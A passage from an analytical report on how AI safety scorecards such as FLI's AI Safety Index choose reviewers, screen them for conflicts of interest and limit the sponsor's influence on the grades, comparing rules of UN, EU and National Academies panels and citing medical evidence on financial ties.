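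Both companies are also Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan says in *Latest News* that Anthropic and OpenAI use its platform, and announces that it has raised $40 million. It sells Gray Swan Shade, software that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, and Cygnal, which blocks harmful inputs and outputs while a system is in use. It also offers labs evaluations before release, and promises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* that the findings will be "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document in which a developer describes a new model. Gray Swan's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists nine such documents from Anthropic that drew on the company's research.

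There may be a personal tie as well. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, a short undated news summary, describes Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. Anyone relying on the tracker would need to check whether he still is. Board members have duties to the organisation, so this tie would be stronger than most that panel members declare.

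These ties could have affected the ranking only through the design of the tests, such as which scenarios to include and what counts as cheating, because software runs the tests the same way for every model. The published results offer some evidence against such favouritism. Google's models range from 8.0%, for Gemini 4 Neon, to 62.8%, and a bias for or against particular companies would not produce such a gap between two models from the same company. Gray Swan also says it is trusted by every major frontier lab. If that is right, some developers of low-scoring models are customers too.

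A more plausible concern is that models may become familiar with Gray Swan's style of attack, because the company offers labs a continuous supply of attacks for training models and building safeguards. A model trained on these attacks may do well on other tests by the same researchers, even if it has never seen the items. Its score would then partly reflect how well the lab had absorbed the grader's own advice, as with SaferAI and G42. Comparing the rankings with those from testers who sell nothing to the labs would help show how much this matters.

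The site for Gray Swan's tracker describes its methods and includes an independence policy, a way to report errors and a change log. A December 2 entry in the change log mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark but doesn't explain what Meta contributed. The same entry adds results for a version of an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that Gray Swan also tests one of its own products.

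The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for them to have no other significant commercial business with those companies. The condition is meant for a different kind of work, and Gray Swan does not need inside access to run a public tracker. But a sponsor that wanted to hold a testing company to the standard expected of a panel could adopt the same condition.

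Automated tests also cover only part of what the Index grades. They can measure how a model behaves. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform that does this, which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI launched in 2025 to track risks from 15 developers' models. But a scorecard still needs people to judge whether staff feel safe reporting a problem or whether a board would stop a profitable release, because no automated test can determine either.

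### GovAI's proposals for who should grade

The fullest proposal about graders predates all four editions of the Index. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI, proposes grading companies' safety plans from A to F on seven criteria and suggests three ways to do the grading.

The simplest option is a survey of independent experts from governments, universities and civil society. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 participants, but concede there may not be enough qualified people with the time. They suggest publishing the average grade for each criterion, the spread of grades and the experts' reasons, so readers can see where the experts disagreed.

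In a Delphi study, the second method, experts first grade separately and then see a summary of everyone's grades and anonymous reasons. They discuss these in a workshop and can revise their grades. The discussion may correct mistakes, such as a reviewer missing a document, but Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. Delphi studies also take a lot of time, so fewer people may complete them.

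The third method is an audit, in which graders can see confidential documents and speak to key staff. The graders might come from a university, a non-profit or an audit firm. Their access would give them much of the knowledge that makes former lab staff attractive as graders. But in the version Alaga and colleagues describe, the company commissions the audit and so chooses its graders. Graders in a survey lack this access but are more independent of the company.

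Stelling and colleagues later described the GovAI rubric as a proposal that nobody had applied. Their own ratings instead used different criteria and relied on SaferAI's staff. The Index comes closest to the survey, but it has never had more than eight reviewers and does not publish the spread of their grades.

Adding more reviewers with similar backgrounds might help little. If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.3, the formula in the previous section makes seven reviewers equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and 20 reviewers equivalent to only 3.0. If a more varied panel reduced the correlation to 0.1, seven reviewers would be equivalent to 4.4. These correlations are only illustrations, and people from different professions can still share the same blind spots, particularly if the sponsor picks reviewers who agree with it.

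Brundage's idea of an audit team is closer to this second approach. He suggested to Kahn that a team might combine people from an established audit firm, a computer security testing company and an AI safety non-profit, perhaps with an academic. A scorecard panel could do something similar. Replacing two of the Index's academics with an auditor and an employment lawyer would probably help it grade Governance & Accountability more accurately than adding another 13 academics would.

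## Recruiting reviewers and screening them for conflicts of interest

Once a sponsor has decided what mix of academics, auditors and lawyers it wants, it has to find them and check them for conflicts of interest. The full procedure consists of a call or invitation, an eligibility rule, a declaration of interests, screening, any recusals, publication, and the eventual replacement of reviewers. Several official bodies that appoint AI experts have put most of these steps in writing, but FLI has published very little about any of them.

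The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that its selection of reviewers for the December 2024 edition "focused on academia rather than industry to reduce potential conflicts of interest". In July 2025, it said instead that it had chosen members for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", and it repeated this in July 2026. The later claim is stronger because it says reviewers have no conflicts rather than fewer, but FLI did not explain the change. Its accounts of its method for these three editions appear to include no definition of conflict of interest, declaration form, recusal rule or term limit. FLI may well ask reviewers about their ties in private, but readers can't tell what it asked or what answer would have kept someone off the panel.

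### Four official bodies

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which each year summarises research on AI's risks and opportunities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets rules for a scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. A third body advises the chair of the International AI Safety Report, a research review that the British government commissioned. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out how this body works.

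The fourth example is older and not specific to AI. The US National Academies appoint committees of volunteers to write reports for the government, and adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy for these committees in September 2021. The watchdog group POGO (2021) described that policy in a letter asking the Academies to tighten it.

| Panel | How members get on it | Size | Ties to industry | What members disclose | Term |
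|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Index | FLI selects them | 6 to 8 | None that FLI considers a conflict | No requirement found | No limit found |
| UN scientific panel | Open call; the Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints | 40 | No bar in the founding resolution | All financial, professional and personal conflicts, at nomination and afterwards | 3 years |
| EU scientific panel | Open call; the Commission appoints | 60 | No job or contract with an AI provider | Public declaration, mostly covering five years, including relevant family interests | 2 years, renewable |
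| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominate | 30 countries and 3 international bodies in 2025 | No bar found | Reports should be open about contributors' interests | Review after each AI summit |
| National Academies study committees | The Academies propose names, then take public comments | Varies | Current conflicts disqualify, with exceptions | Relevant ties and public statements from the past five years | One study |

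None of these bodies gives companies letter grades. The EU panel comes closest, since its members can alert the Commission's AI Office that a particular company's model may pose risks across the EU. Of the three AI panels, it also has the strictest rules on ties to AI companies.

### Call or invitation

FLI picks its reviewers and does not mention an open call. Inviting reviewers is quick and lets the sponsor approach people whose work it already knows, but it also tends to produce a panel from the sponsor's own circle. This may be partly why so many Index reviewers have come from Berkeley and Mila.

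An open call reaches more people but takes much longer. The EU's call opened on June 16, 2025, and closed on September 14, but the Commission did not announce its 60 experts until June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. FLI publishes an edition about every six months, so it could not run a call like that for each one. It could run one every two years and, like the EU, keep a reserve list of qualified candidates it doesn't appoint.

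Even an open call may not bring in many new leading experts. Yoshua Bengio, who graded companies for the first Index, now co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report* (UK government, 2024).

The UN allows at most two members of its panel to share a nationality and at most two to share an affiliation. The July 2026 Index panel had two members from Mila, Krueger and Maharaj, which the affiliation limit would have allowed. But two members are 29% of a panel of seven and only 5% of a panel of 40, so a limit of one member per institution would be more sensible for a scorecard.

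A sponsor could also let outside organisations nominate reviewers. The governments behind the International AI Safety Report nominate its advisory panel, although the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the text. For a scorecard, a consumer group and an association of auditors might each fill one seat. Outside nomination makes the panel less dependent on the sponsor but brings in the nominators' interests. When the UN appointed its panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports.

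Pay affects who can agree to serve as a reviewer. The Index's reviewers are volunteers, which is easier for a salaried professor than for a self-employed auditor who would lose a week's fees. The EU pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office requests. A scorecard's sponsor could also pay reviewers a fixed rate, though any fee would give them some financial tie to the sponsor.

### Who is eligible

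"Absence of conflicts of interest" could mean either a narrow or a broad ban on ties to AI companies. The EU bars anyone who works for, or has a contract with, any provider of AI systems, not only frontier companies. Read literally, this would exclude a professor who pays for a chatbot, but the regulation limits the ban to relationships that could affect the expert's independence.

The EU's ban does not cover past jobs. The European Commission lists AVERI co-founder Miles Brundage as a panel member. His years at OpenAI belong in his declaration but don't disqualify him.

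The UN allows current company employees too. Its *Panel Members* lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, as well as Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud. This is defensible for a 40-member panel that summarises research, because companies do much of the research and other members can correct a biased colleague. But an employee of Google DeepMind could not credibly give the company a letter grade, even with full disclosure.

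Strict rules can also exclude experts. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), points out that ties to industry may go along with expertise.

 

A conflict-of-interest threshold that applies to each asset separately can miss large total holdings. The National Academies ignore any single financial asset worth less than $15,000, and POGO objects that a committee member could hold that much in any number of companies. A reviewer with $14,999 each in Google, Meta and Alibaba would hold almost $45,000 in graded companies and have no conflict under that rule. Barring reviewers from owning shares in any graded company would close this gap. Because many professors' pensions include some Google stock, it would make sense to exempt diversified funds, as the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and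 Conflicts of Interest* (2025) does for the Academies' oversight boards.

The definition of a conflict of interest also needs a time span. The Academies' 2021 policy disqualifies people only for current ties. POGO wants any relevant relationship from the previous ten years to count, which would rule out nearly all former lab staff. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* uses a definition from medicine that covers past, current and expected interests. For AI, expected interests could include the hope of a job at a graded company.

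### Declaring and checking interests

The form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) is a good starting point for a sponsor. It asks about:

- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts
- seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies
- research support
- investments above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes
- patents and other intellectual property
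- expert testimony and posts that involved defending an opinion
- close relatives' interests
- anything else that could seem to undermine independence

The question on research support covers both the applicant and the applicant's research group. It includes help other than money, so free credits for using a company's models would count. It also includes support from non-profits with an interest in the field, so applicants would report a grant from a scorecard's sponsor as well as one from a lab.

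POGO recommends two additional rules that would suit AI. People who work through a consultancy should name the clients who ultimately paid for the work, and anyone whose confidentiality agreements prevent them from disclosing a relevant tie should not serve. The second rule would especially affect former lab staff and academics who advise companies privately, but without it a sponsor could appoint reviewers with ties it has no way to assess.

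The EU's AI Office checks applicants' answers by looking for possible conflicts in their publications and other public information. Commission staff decide whether an interest amounts to a conflict, and can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions.

Research on medical guidelines suggests that this check is worth doing. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines and found that only one contained a statement about its authors' conflicts. The researchers found conflicts for 135 of the 254 authors, or 53%. Rules are not much more effective without enforcement. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts, but 25 of them had produced a guideline in which most members disclosed financial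 relationships with biomedical companies.

### Recusal

FLI assigns reviewers to domains by expertise and does not mention conflicts of interest, but it could easily keep a reviewer out of a domain because of one.

The EU can exclude panel members from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. Members of the National Academies' oversight boards cannot take part in a decision in which they have a financial conflict. They can take part if they have weaker ties, such as recent unpaid service on a company's advisory board, but they must tell their colleagues, who can then take those ties into account when judging their arguments. Telling colleagues would achieve less on the Index, where reviewers' grades go into an average and FLI describes no discussion between them, so readers would need to know about the ties.

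Because scorecards rank companies against each other, a reviewer with a tie to one company should normally not grade any company in that domain. On a small panel, this can leave too few graders, so a sponsor that enforces recusal needs spare reviewers. Under FLI's December 2025 minimum of three graders per domain, two recusals from a domain with four graders would have left it without a score.

### Publication and replacement

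The EU publishes each expert's CV and declaration of interests, while FLI publishes only a short biography. The EU also tries to keep the declaration forms out of search results, which is a reasonable compromise between transparency and privacy. The UN resolution requires members to disclose conflicts but does not specify that the disclosures will be public.

The National Academies name proposed committee members and give the public 20 days to comment. POGO complains that the announcements usually contain only cursory biographies and leave out potential conflicts, so the public has little to comment on. The Academies do publish conflicts in the final reports, a change Taylor reported in 2017 in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*.

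In one of those reports, from February 2021, an Academies committee advised Congress not to make drug companies repay the cost of medicine wasted because of oversized vials. The report disclosed that two of the 14 members had conflicts that the Academies considered unavoidable, but POGO found that at least seven others had current or past financial ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One of them was working as an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while he served on the committee. This does not prove that the ties caused the recommendation, but readers should have been able to consider them.

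A scorecard's sponsor could invite comments on proposed reviewers too. Graded companies would surely complain about strict reviewers, so the sponsor should ask only for facts about undisclosed ties.

If FLI had used the EU's two-year term, the four reviewers who have served on every panel would be due for renewal in December 2026. EU members can be reappointed, so such a term is mainly a chance to recheck their ties and consider other candidates. Replacing two of seven reviewers in each edition would keep most of the panel from one edition to the next, and reviewers would serve just under two years on average.

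### Evidence that financial ties matter

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where drug companies often pay the experts who advise on their products. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined earlier studies that compared how often documents with and without financial conflicts favoured a drug or medical device. A relative risk of 1.2 means that documents with conflicts were 1.2 times as likely to favour the product.

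| Type of document | Documents in the analysis | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Reports of advisory committees | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews of research | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types together | All of the above | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

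Each of the four intervals includes 1, so each is consistent with conflicts making no difference. The interval for the combined result excludes 1, but the team had not planned that analysis in advance. An analysis of 17,816 individual advisory committee votes gave a smaller and more precise estimate. Members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval (1.07 to 1.21).

These numbers could be too high or too low. Of the 21 studies in the review, 15 compared documents that might have differed in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered. If experts with industry ties happen to assess better drugs, they will vote for approval more often without being biased. On the other hand, 11 studies relied entirely on the conflicts that authors disclosed. Any author who hid a conflict would have counted as having none, which would make the two groups look more alike than they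 were.

Pham-Kanter (2014) compared different kinds of ties among 1,379 members of FDA drug committees, who cast 15,739 votes between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, those with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. Those who served on an advisory board only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. If members without ties voted in favour half the time, these two groups would do so about 60% and 83% of the time.

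Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not clearly differ from members with no ties (1.16 times the odds, *p* = 0.48), perhaps because their interests cancelled out.

Biased votes do not always change a committee's decision. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported on a study of 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. The study found only a weak relationship between some conflicts and votes, and found that excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) described later research that reached a similar conclusion.

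That is less reassuring for the Index than for the FDA. A committee that votes 10 to 3 reaches the same decision if one member switches sides, but the Index averages its grades, so changing any one of them changes the score. In a domain with three graders, one reviewer who grades a company a full letter too high raises its score by 0.33, roughly the difference between a C and a C+.

### From drug companies to critics of AI companies

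The medical evidence applies best to a reviewer who takes money from a graded company. It suggests the scorecard's sponsor should worry most about people who advise one company and none of its rivals. But Pham-Kanter's result for members with ties to both a company and its rivals doesn't show that a reviewer can safely advise several AI companies. The FDA committees considered one company's drug at a time, so a vote that pleased one client might disappoint another. A scorecard can give every company a good grade or every company a bad one, so a reviewer who advises five of them might be lenient with all five.

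There is much less evidence about unpaid critics. They are usually suspected of grading too harshly, whereas these studies tested whether paid experts were too favourable. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one study of non-financial conflicts, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval (0.92 to 4.77) includes no difference. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so this conflict is partly financial.

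The problem may not be confined to money. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that authors with conflicts may cite and interpret research selectively to confirm what they already believe, which people can do without being paid. The estimate was also highest for opinion pieces, though it was too imprecise to support much of an argument. Opinion pieces give authors the most freedom, and the Index gives its reviewers a lot of freedom too.

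Money from a sponsor that campaigns on AI risk resembles drug-company money more than an unpaid opinion does. The parallel is imperfect because a drug company earns revenue from an approval, while a non-profit earns none directly from giving a company a D. Nobody seems to have measured whether funding from such sponsors lowers grades, so a sponsor should screen for it as a risk of unknown size.

### Screening an invented reviewer

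A sponsor could screen its reviewers with the questions that FLI's 2026 survey asks companies about the outside evaluators who test their models. These include questions about financial ties, governance ties and "material commercial dependency". FLI added them to assess how independent the evaluators were, and it publishes the companies' answers. The sponsor could ask each reviewer about ties to every graded company and to the sponsor itself.

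Carla is a hypothetical former airline inspector whose research group has a budget of $1 million a year and depends on grants from the sponsor and one graded company.

| Question | Towards the graded company | Towards the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties? | Yes. It gives her group $100,000 a year and free use of its models. | Yes. It gives her group $450,000 a year. |
| Governance ties? | Yes. She sits, unpaid, on a committee that advises it on releasing new models. | Yes. One of its directors sits on her group's steering board. |
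| Material dependency? | Probably not. Her university would replace the grant, though two projects need the free access. | Yes. Without the grant, she would have to dismiss half her staff. |

Carla's governance tie to the company is a more serious conflict than the money, because she would be grading safety decisions she had advised on. Leaving the committee now would not change that for models already released.

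Whether she has a conflict depends on whose rules the sponsor uses. If she signed the grant agreement herself, the EU's ban on contracts with AI providers would probably exclude her. She might have no conflict under the National Academies' definition for their oversight boards, because it exempts research grants awarded on merit without restrictions on the work and includes advisory roles only if they are paid. In that case, she would only have to tell her colleagues about the committee.

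Carla could not remove the conflict created by the sponsor's grant by stepping aside from grading one company or a whole domain, because every part of the scorecard belongs to the sponsor. The EU's ban would not help either, since it covers only AI providers. The same problem would arise with Ana, the invented campaigner funded by the sponsor, who would fail the test for the sponsor despite passing it for all nine companies.

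The sponsor should not give Carla a vote while the grant lasts, because half her staff's jobs depend on it. The sponsor could still ask her to help write the questions on incident reporting, which she knows well from aviation, and it could name her and the grant in the report.

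## Limiting the sponsor's influence on the grades

A sponsor that keeps people like Carla off its panel can still influence the grades, because it chooses the questions, gathers the evidence and writes up the results. FLI does all of this for the Index while campaigning for laws that would restrict the graded companies. Its published records also show that it has funded organisations run by some of the reviewers.

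### FLI's campaigns and money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. In a press release about research grants, FLI (2024) said it was best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on advanced AI development, and it also mentioned its work on the EU's AI Act. FLI is in the EU's register of organisations that try to influence EU policy, and it has listed staff who deal with US states and the United Nations.

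In October 2025, FLI launched the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an FLI press release, presents the statement as FLI's initiative, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on October 22 that FLI had organised it.

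FLI's campaigning grew in 2026. In February it started Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation that began in five US states and could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). In March it promoted 33 principles, including criminal liability for AI executives responsible for certain serious harms. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists FLI and David Krueger's non-profit, Evitable, among the organisations that signed them. FLI also ran the accompanying survey of 1,004 likely voters, which it published as *New Poll* (2026).

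FLI has taken a position on some of the graded companies by name. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, reproduces the terms of FLI's Buterin Fellowships for researchers. Fellows agree that a company racing to build human-level or superhuman AI, without pushing for strong binding regulation, is "a net negative for humanity". The terms give Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples, and all five are among the nine companies in the July 2026 Index. A fellow who joins one of the five within two years of finishing must give half of their pay to charity. The copy is undated, and FLI may have changed the terms since.

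FLI doesn't depend on any of these companies for money. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, it refuses donations from AI companies and governments. Its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made an unconditional gift in 2021 and has no role in its decisions. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts the gift at $665.8 million. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach, and paid for much of this from its reserves because it did little fundraising. Because of these reserves, FLI has less need than most campaigning groups to attract donors with alarming grades, and few outsiders could pressure it to run the Index differently.

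### What FLI decides and what it leaves to the panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it developed the Index "together with an independent panel", but according to its description of the method, the panel only grades the companies on evidence that FLI has already chosen and arranged.

| Decision | Who makes it | Example from the July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | FLI | It added Robert Trager |
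| Companies | FLI | It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although no DeepSeek model was in the top ten for ability |
| Domains and indicators | FLI | It made Existential Safety one of six equal domains |
| Evidence and survey questions | FLI | It asked companies about their ties to outside evaluators |
| Meaning of each letter grade | FLI | An A in Information Sharing requires support for stronger safety standards |
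| Weight of each indicator within a domain | Each reviewer | Unpublished |
| Letter grades | Each reviewer | FLI publishes only averages |
| Key findings and publicity | FLI, drawing on reviewers' comments | It chose which comments to quote |

FLI's staff apply the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company, which should limit bias in what they collect, but they also interpret some of the evidence for the panel. In the section of the grading sheets on how openly companies discuss extreme risks, most entries open with FLI's verdict on the company. For example, the staff write that at Anthropic "leadership conviction and corporate commitment have begun to move in opposite directions". Their evidence is that its chief executive's warnings have become sharper while the company has dropped a promise to act on its own. The verdict may well be right, but all seven reviewers read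 it before the evidence, which makes them less likely to reach different verdicts.

FLI has more freedom after the grading. Its first recommendation to Anthropic in July 2026 was to restore the pause commitments the company had weakened, and FLI itself has campaigned for a pause since 2023. Reviewers could write recommendations, but readers can't tell whether all seven made this one or only one did.

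The publicity also mixes the panel's findings with FLI's political message. The press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". It also reports that Z.ai's chief executive had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, without mentioning at that point that FLI organised it.

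### Indicators taken from FLI's own work

Z.ai's signature also counted towards its grade. The ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain include whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement and whether it answered FLI's survey for the Index.

FLI launched the statement on October 22, 2025, and stopped collecting evidence for its December edition on November 8, so the companies had 17 days to respond to the campaign before it became part of their assessment. In the July 2026 grading sheet, FLI describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition, without identifying itself as the organiser. FLI links itself to the statement only in a later entry about Z.ai, where it writes "the FLI's superintelligence statement".

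| Company | Superintelligence Statement | FLI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 current staff signed, but no leaders | Answered |
| OpenAI | 4 current staff signed, but no leaders | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | 5 current staff signed, but no leaders | Answered |
| Meta | Nobody | Answered |
| Z.ai | Chief executive signed | Answered |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Nobody | No answer |

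FLI argues that endorsement matters because it publicly commits people and organisations to restraint, especially when leaders sign. It is reasonable to want to know whether a company trying to build superintelligence has made such a commitment, but a signature on one letter is a poor measure of that. According to the July 2026 report's own introduction, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause, though all three attached heavy conditions. A reviewer could reasonably give them some credit for restraint or none, but the statement indicator covers only signatures, so it leaves these positions out.

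It is also unclear what a reviewer should conclude from the staff signatures. The six employees signed the letter in their own names, which does not commit Anthropic to anything, and they may have signed because they disagree with its plans.

The grading sheet gives no separate reason for counting survey participation, although it gives one for eight of the other nine indicators. Elsewhere, FLI explains that the survey fills gaps in what companies disclose. A company that answers already benefits because its answers provide evidence in other domains, and this indicator rewards it again for cooperating with FLI. That might be a fair measure of openness, but a company could have good reasons for refusing to help an organisation that campaigns against its business.

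Z.ai's signature may also have counted twice. A separate indicator on how openly companies discuss extreme risks includes signed statements, and the signature is the first evidence listed for Z.ai.

### How much these indicators can change a grade

Suppose reviewers give all ten Information Sharing indicators equal weight. The six domains count equally, so the statement and the survey together make up 2/10 × 1/6 = 1/30 of the overall grade. The top grade, A+, is worth 4.3 points, so getting full marks instead of zero on both indicators raises the overall grade by 4.3/30, or about 0.14 points. The statement alone accounts for half of that, about 0.07 points.

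This maximum of about 0.14 points is less than half the usual step between neighbouring grades, such as the 0.3 points between a C and a C+. It could still have affected the order of two companies in July 2026, when Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 points and Alibaba Cloud came sixth with 0.87. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. If doing both earned Z.ai even a tenth of the maximum, about 0.014 points, it could owe its fifth place to those two indicators. No other neighbouring pair was both that close in score and that different on the two indicators.

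The actual effect could be smaller or larger, because reviewers choose their own weights. A reviewer who thinks the statement is irrelevant can ignore it. If every reviewer based half of the domain grade on the two indicators, the maximum effect would rise to 0.36 points. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a D for Information Sharing, so the effect was probably not large, although the averages behind those letters may differ.

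An indicator can also make the whole industry look worse without changing the order of the companies within a domain. If every company scores zero on one of ten equally weighted indicators, each company's domain score is nine tenths of its average on the other nine. An average of 3.3 becomes 2.97, and an average of 1.0 becomes 0.9. The statement indicator comes close to this if reviewers give credit only for leaders' signatures, because eight of the nine companies then fail it.

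FLI's choice of domains has a much larger effect of the same kind. No company got higher than a D+ for Existential Safety in July 2026. If FLI had left that domain out and averaged the other five, Anthropic would have scored about 2.9 (B-) instead of 2.66 (C+), and OpenAI would have had a C+ instead of a C. The top four companies would have stayed in the same order.

FLI acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover this domain, but included it because prominent researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio, consider planning for existential risk urgent. FLI had good reason to do so, since a scorecard that ignored the worst possible outcomes would have a serious gap. But a sponsor concerned mainly with privacy or jobs would have chosen a different sixth domain and might have published higher grades. The finding that no company scores above a C+ therefore depends partly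 on what FLI chose to measure.

FLI's political aims also affect what earns a good grade. To earn an A for Information Sharing, a company must advocate "publicly and legislatively" for stronger safety and accountability standards. A company that disclosed everything about its models but opposed new laws would not earn an A.

A separate indicator covers companies' positions on particular bills. As evidence, FLI lists Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that supports AI guardrails. It also lists OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's role in founding Leading the Future, which opposes "burdensome regulation" and has raised more than $125 million. FLI includes OpenAI's statement that it does not directly fund such groups. Political spending is relevant to whether companies mean what they say about safety, but FLI collected this evidence in an election year while running its own campaign against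 what Hardin calls "Big Tech anti-regulation PACs".

Another indicator gives credit for signing the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, a law that FLI worked on. The indicators on the code, the bills, the statement and the survey all overlap with FLI's own work. They make up four of the ten indicators in the domain and, with equal weights, are worth up to 0.29 points. The code and the bills are easier to defend than the statement, because public authorities wrote them and a sponsor with no campaigns might have included both.

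### Grants to reviewers' organisations

FLI's grant records connect it to organisations or programmes led by three of the eleven people who have graded for the Index.

| Reviewer | Organisation and reviewer's role | FLI support on record | Editions graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneha Revanur | Encode, founder and president | $250,000 in 2024 | 4 |
| Stuart Russell | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founder and leader | $1,850,000 in 2024 and $1,950,000 in 2025 | 4 |
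| Stuart Russell | Center for Human-Compatible AI, director | Support in 2023 through another non-profit, amount not listed | 4 |
| Jessica Newman | AI Security Initiative at Berkeley, director | $600,000 in 2023 for a programme that it houses | 3 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) describes FLI's grant to Encode as general support, so Encode could spend the money on any part of its work. FLI's *2024 Grants* includes Encode, so FLI chose it for funding in the same year that Revanur first served on the panel. The records don't show whether FLI made that choice before or after Revanur began serving.

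Russell's tie involves the most money. The two IASEAI grants, which FLI recorded in *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) and a second entry with the same title (2026), total $3.8 million. The later one equals about 7% of all FLI's grants to charities in 2025. The evidence for Russell's role is weaker than the evidence for the grants. *Stuart J. Russell*, an undated biography on a film website, describes him as IASEAI's founder and leader, but FLI's biographies of him for the last two editions don't mention IASEAI.

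His Berkeley centre received help less directly, through a non-profit that provides free services to university research groups. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* includes support for the non-profit's work with the centre. Newman's case is also less direct than Revanur's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley*, the $600,000 was for the AI Policy Hub, a fellowship programme for graduate students that her initiative houses with another Berkeley unit.

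Revanur, Russell and Newman filled 11 of the 28 seats on the four panels. They made up half of the July 2025 panel, and two of them were among the seven reviewers in July 2026. The grants went to organisations, and nothing in the records suggests that FLI paid any reviewer for a grade. FLI may have funded people whose work it admired and then invited them to grade for the same reason. Even so, a reviewer whose organisation may want another grant is not fully independent of FLI.

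As with Carla, how serious the tie is depends partly on how much the organisation needs the money. A $250,000 grant could be most of one organisation's budget and a small part of another's, and FLI's grant records do not give recipients' total income.

FLI discloses all these grants on its website, but its biographies of the reviewers in the December 2025 and July 2026 editions mention none of them. A reader would have to search several grant pages to find them. One sentence in each biography would be enough to tell readers about them.

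The records contain no FLI grant to Krueger's Evitable. The organisation sought donations for communications campaigns and its first employees in a fundraising appeal, Manifund's *Evitable*. FLI's lists for 2023 to 2025 name no organisation led by Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Trager or Yi Zeng. This doesn't rule out funding, because the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* leaves out many of the grants that FLI made through open calls that year. A proper declaration form would ask reviewers about unlisted grants and any FLI fellows they supervise.

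Krueger has a different connection to the evidence. He initiated a statement on extinction risk from AI, which the Center for AI Safety published, and FLI's grading sheets record which company leaders signed it. FLI also gave the Center general support in 2023 and uses the Center's tests as an indicator in the Current Harms domain. Whether Krueger graded either domain is confidential.

### Directors and donors with ties to graded companies

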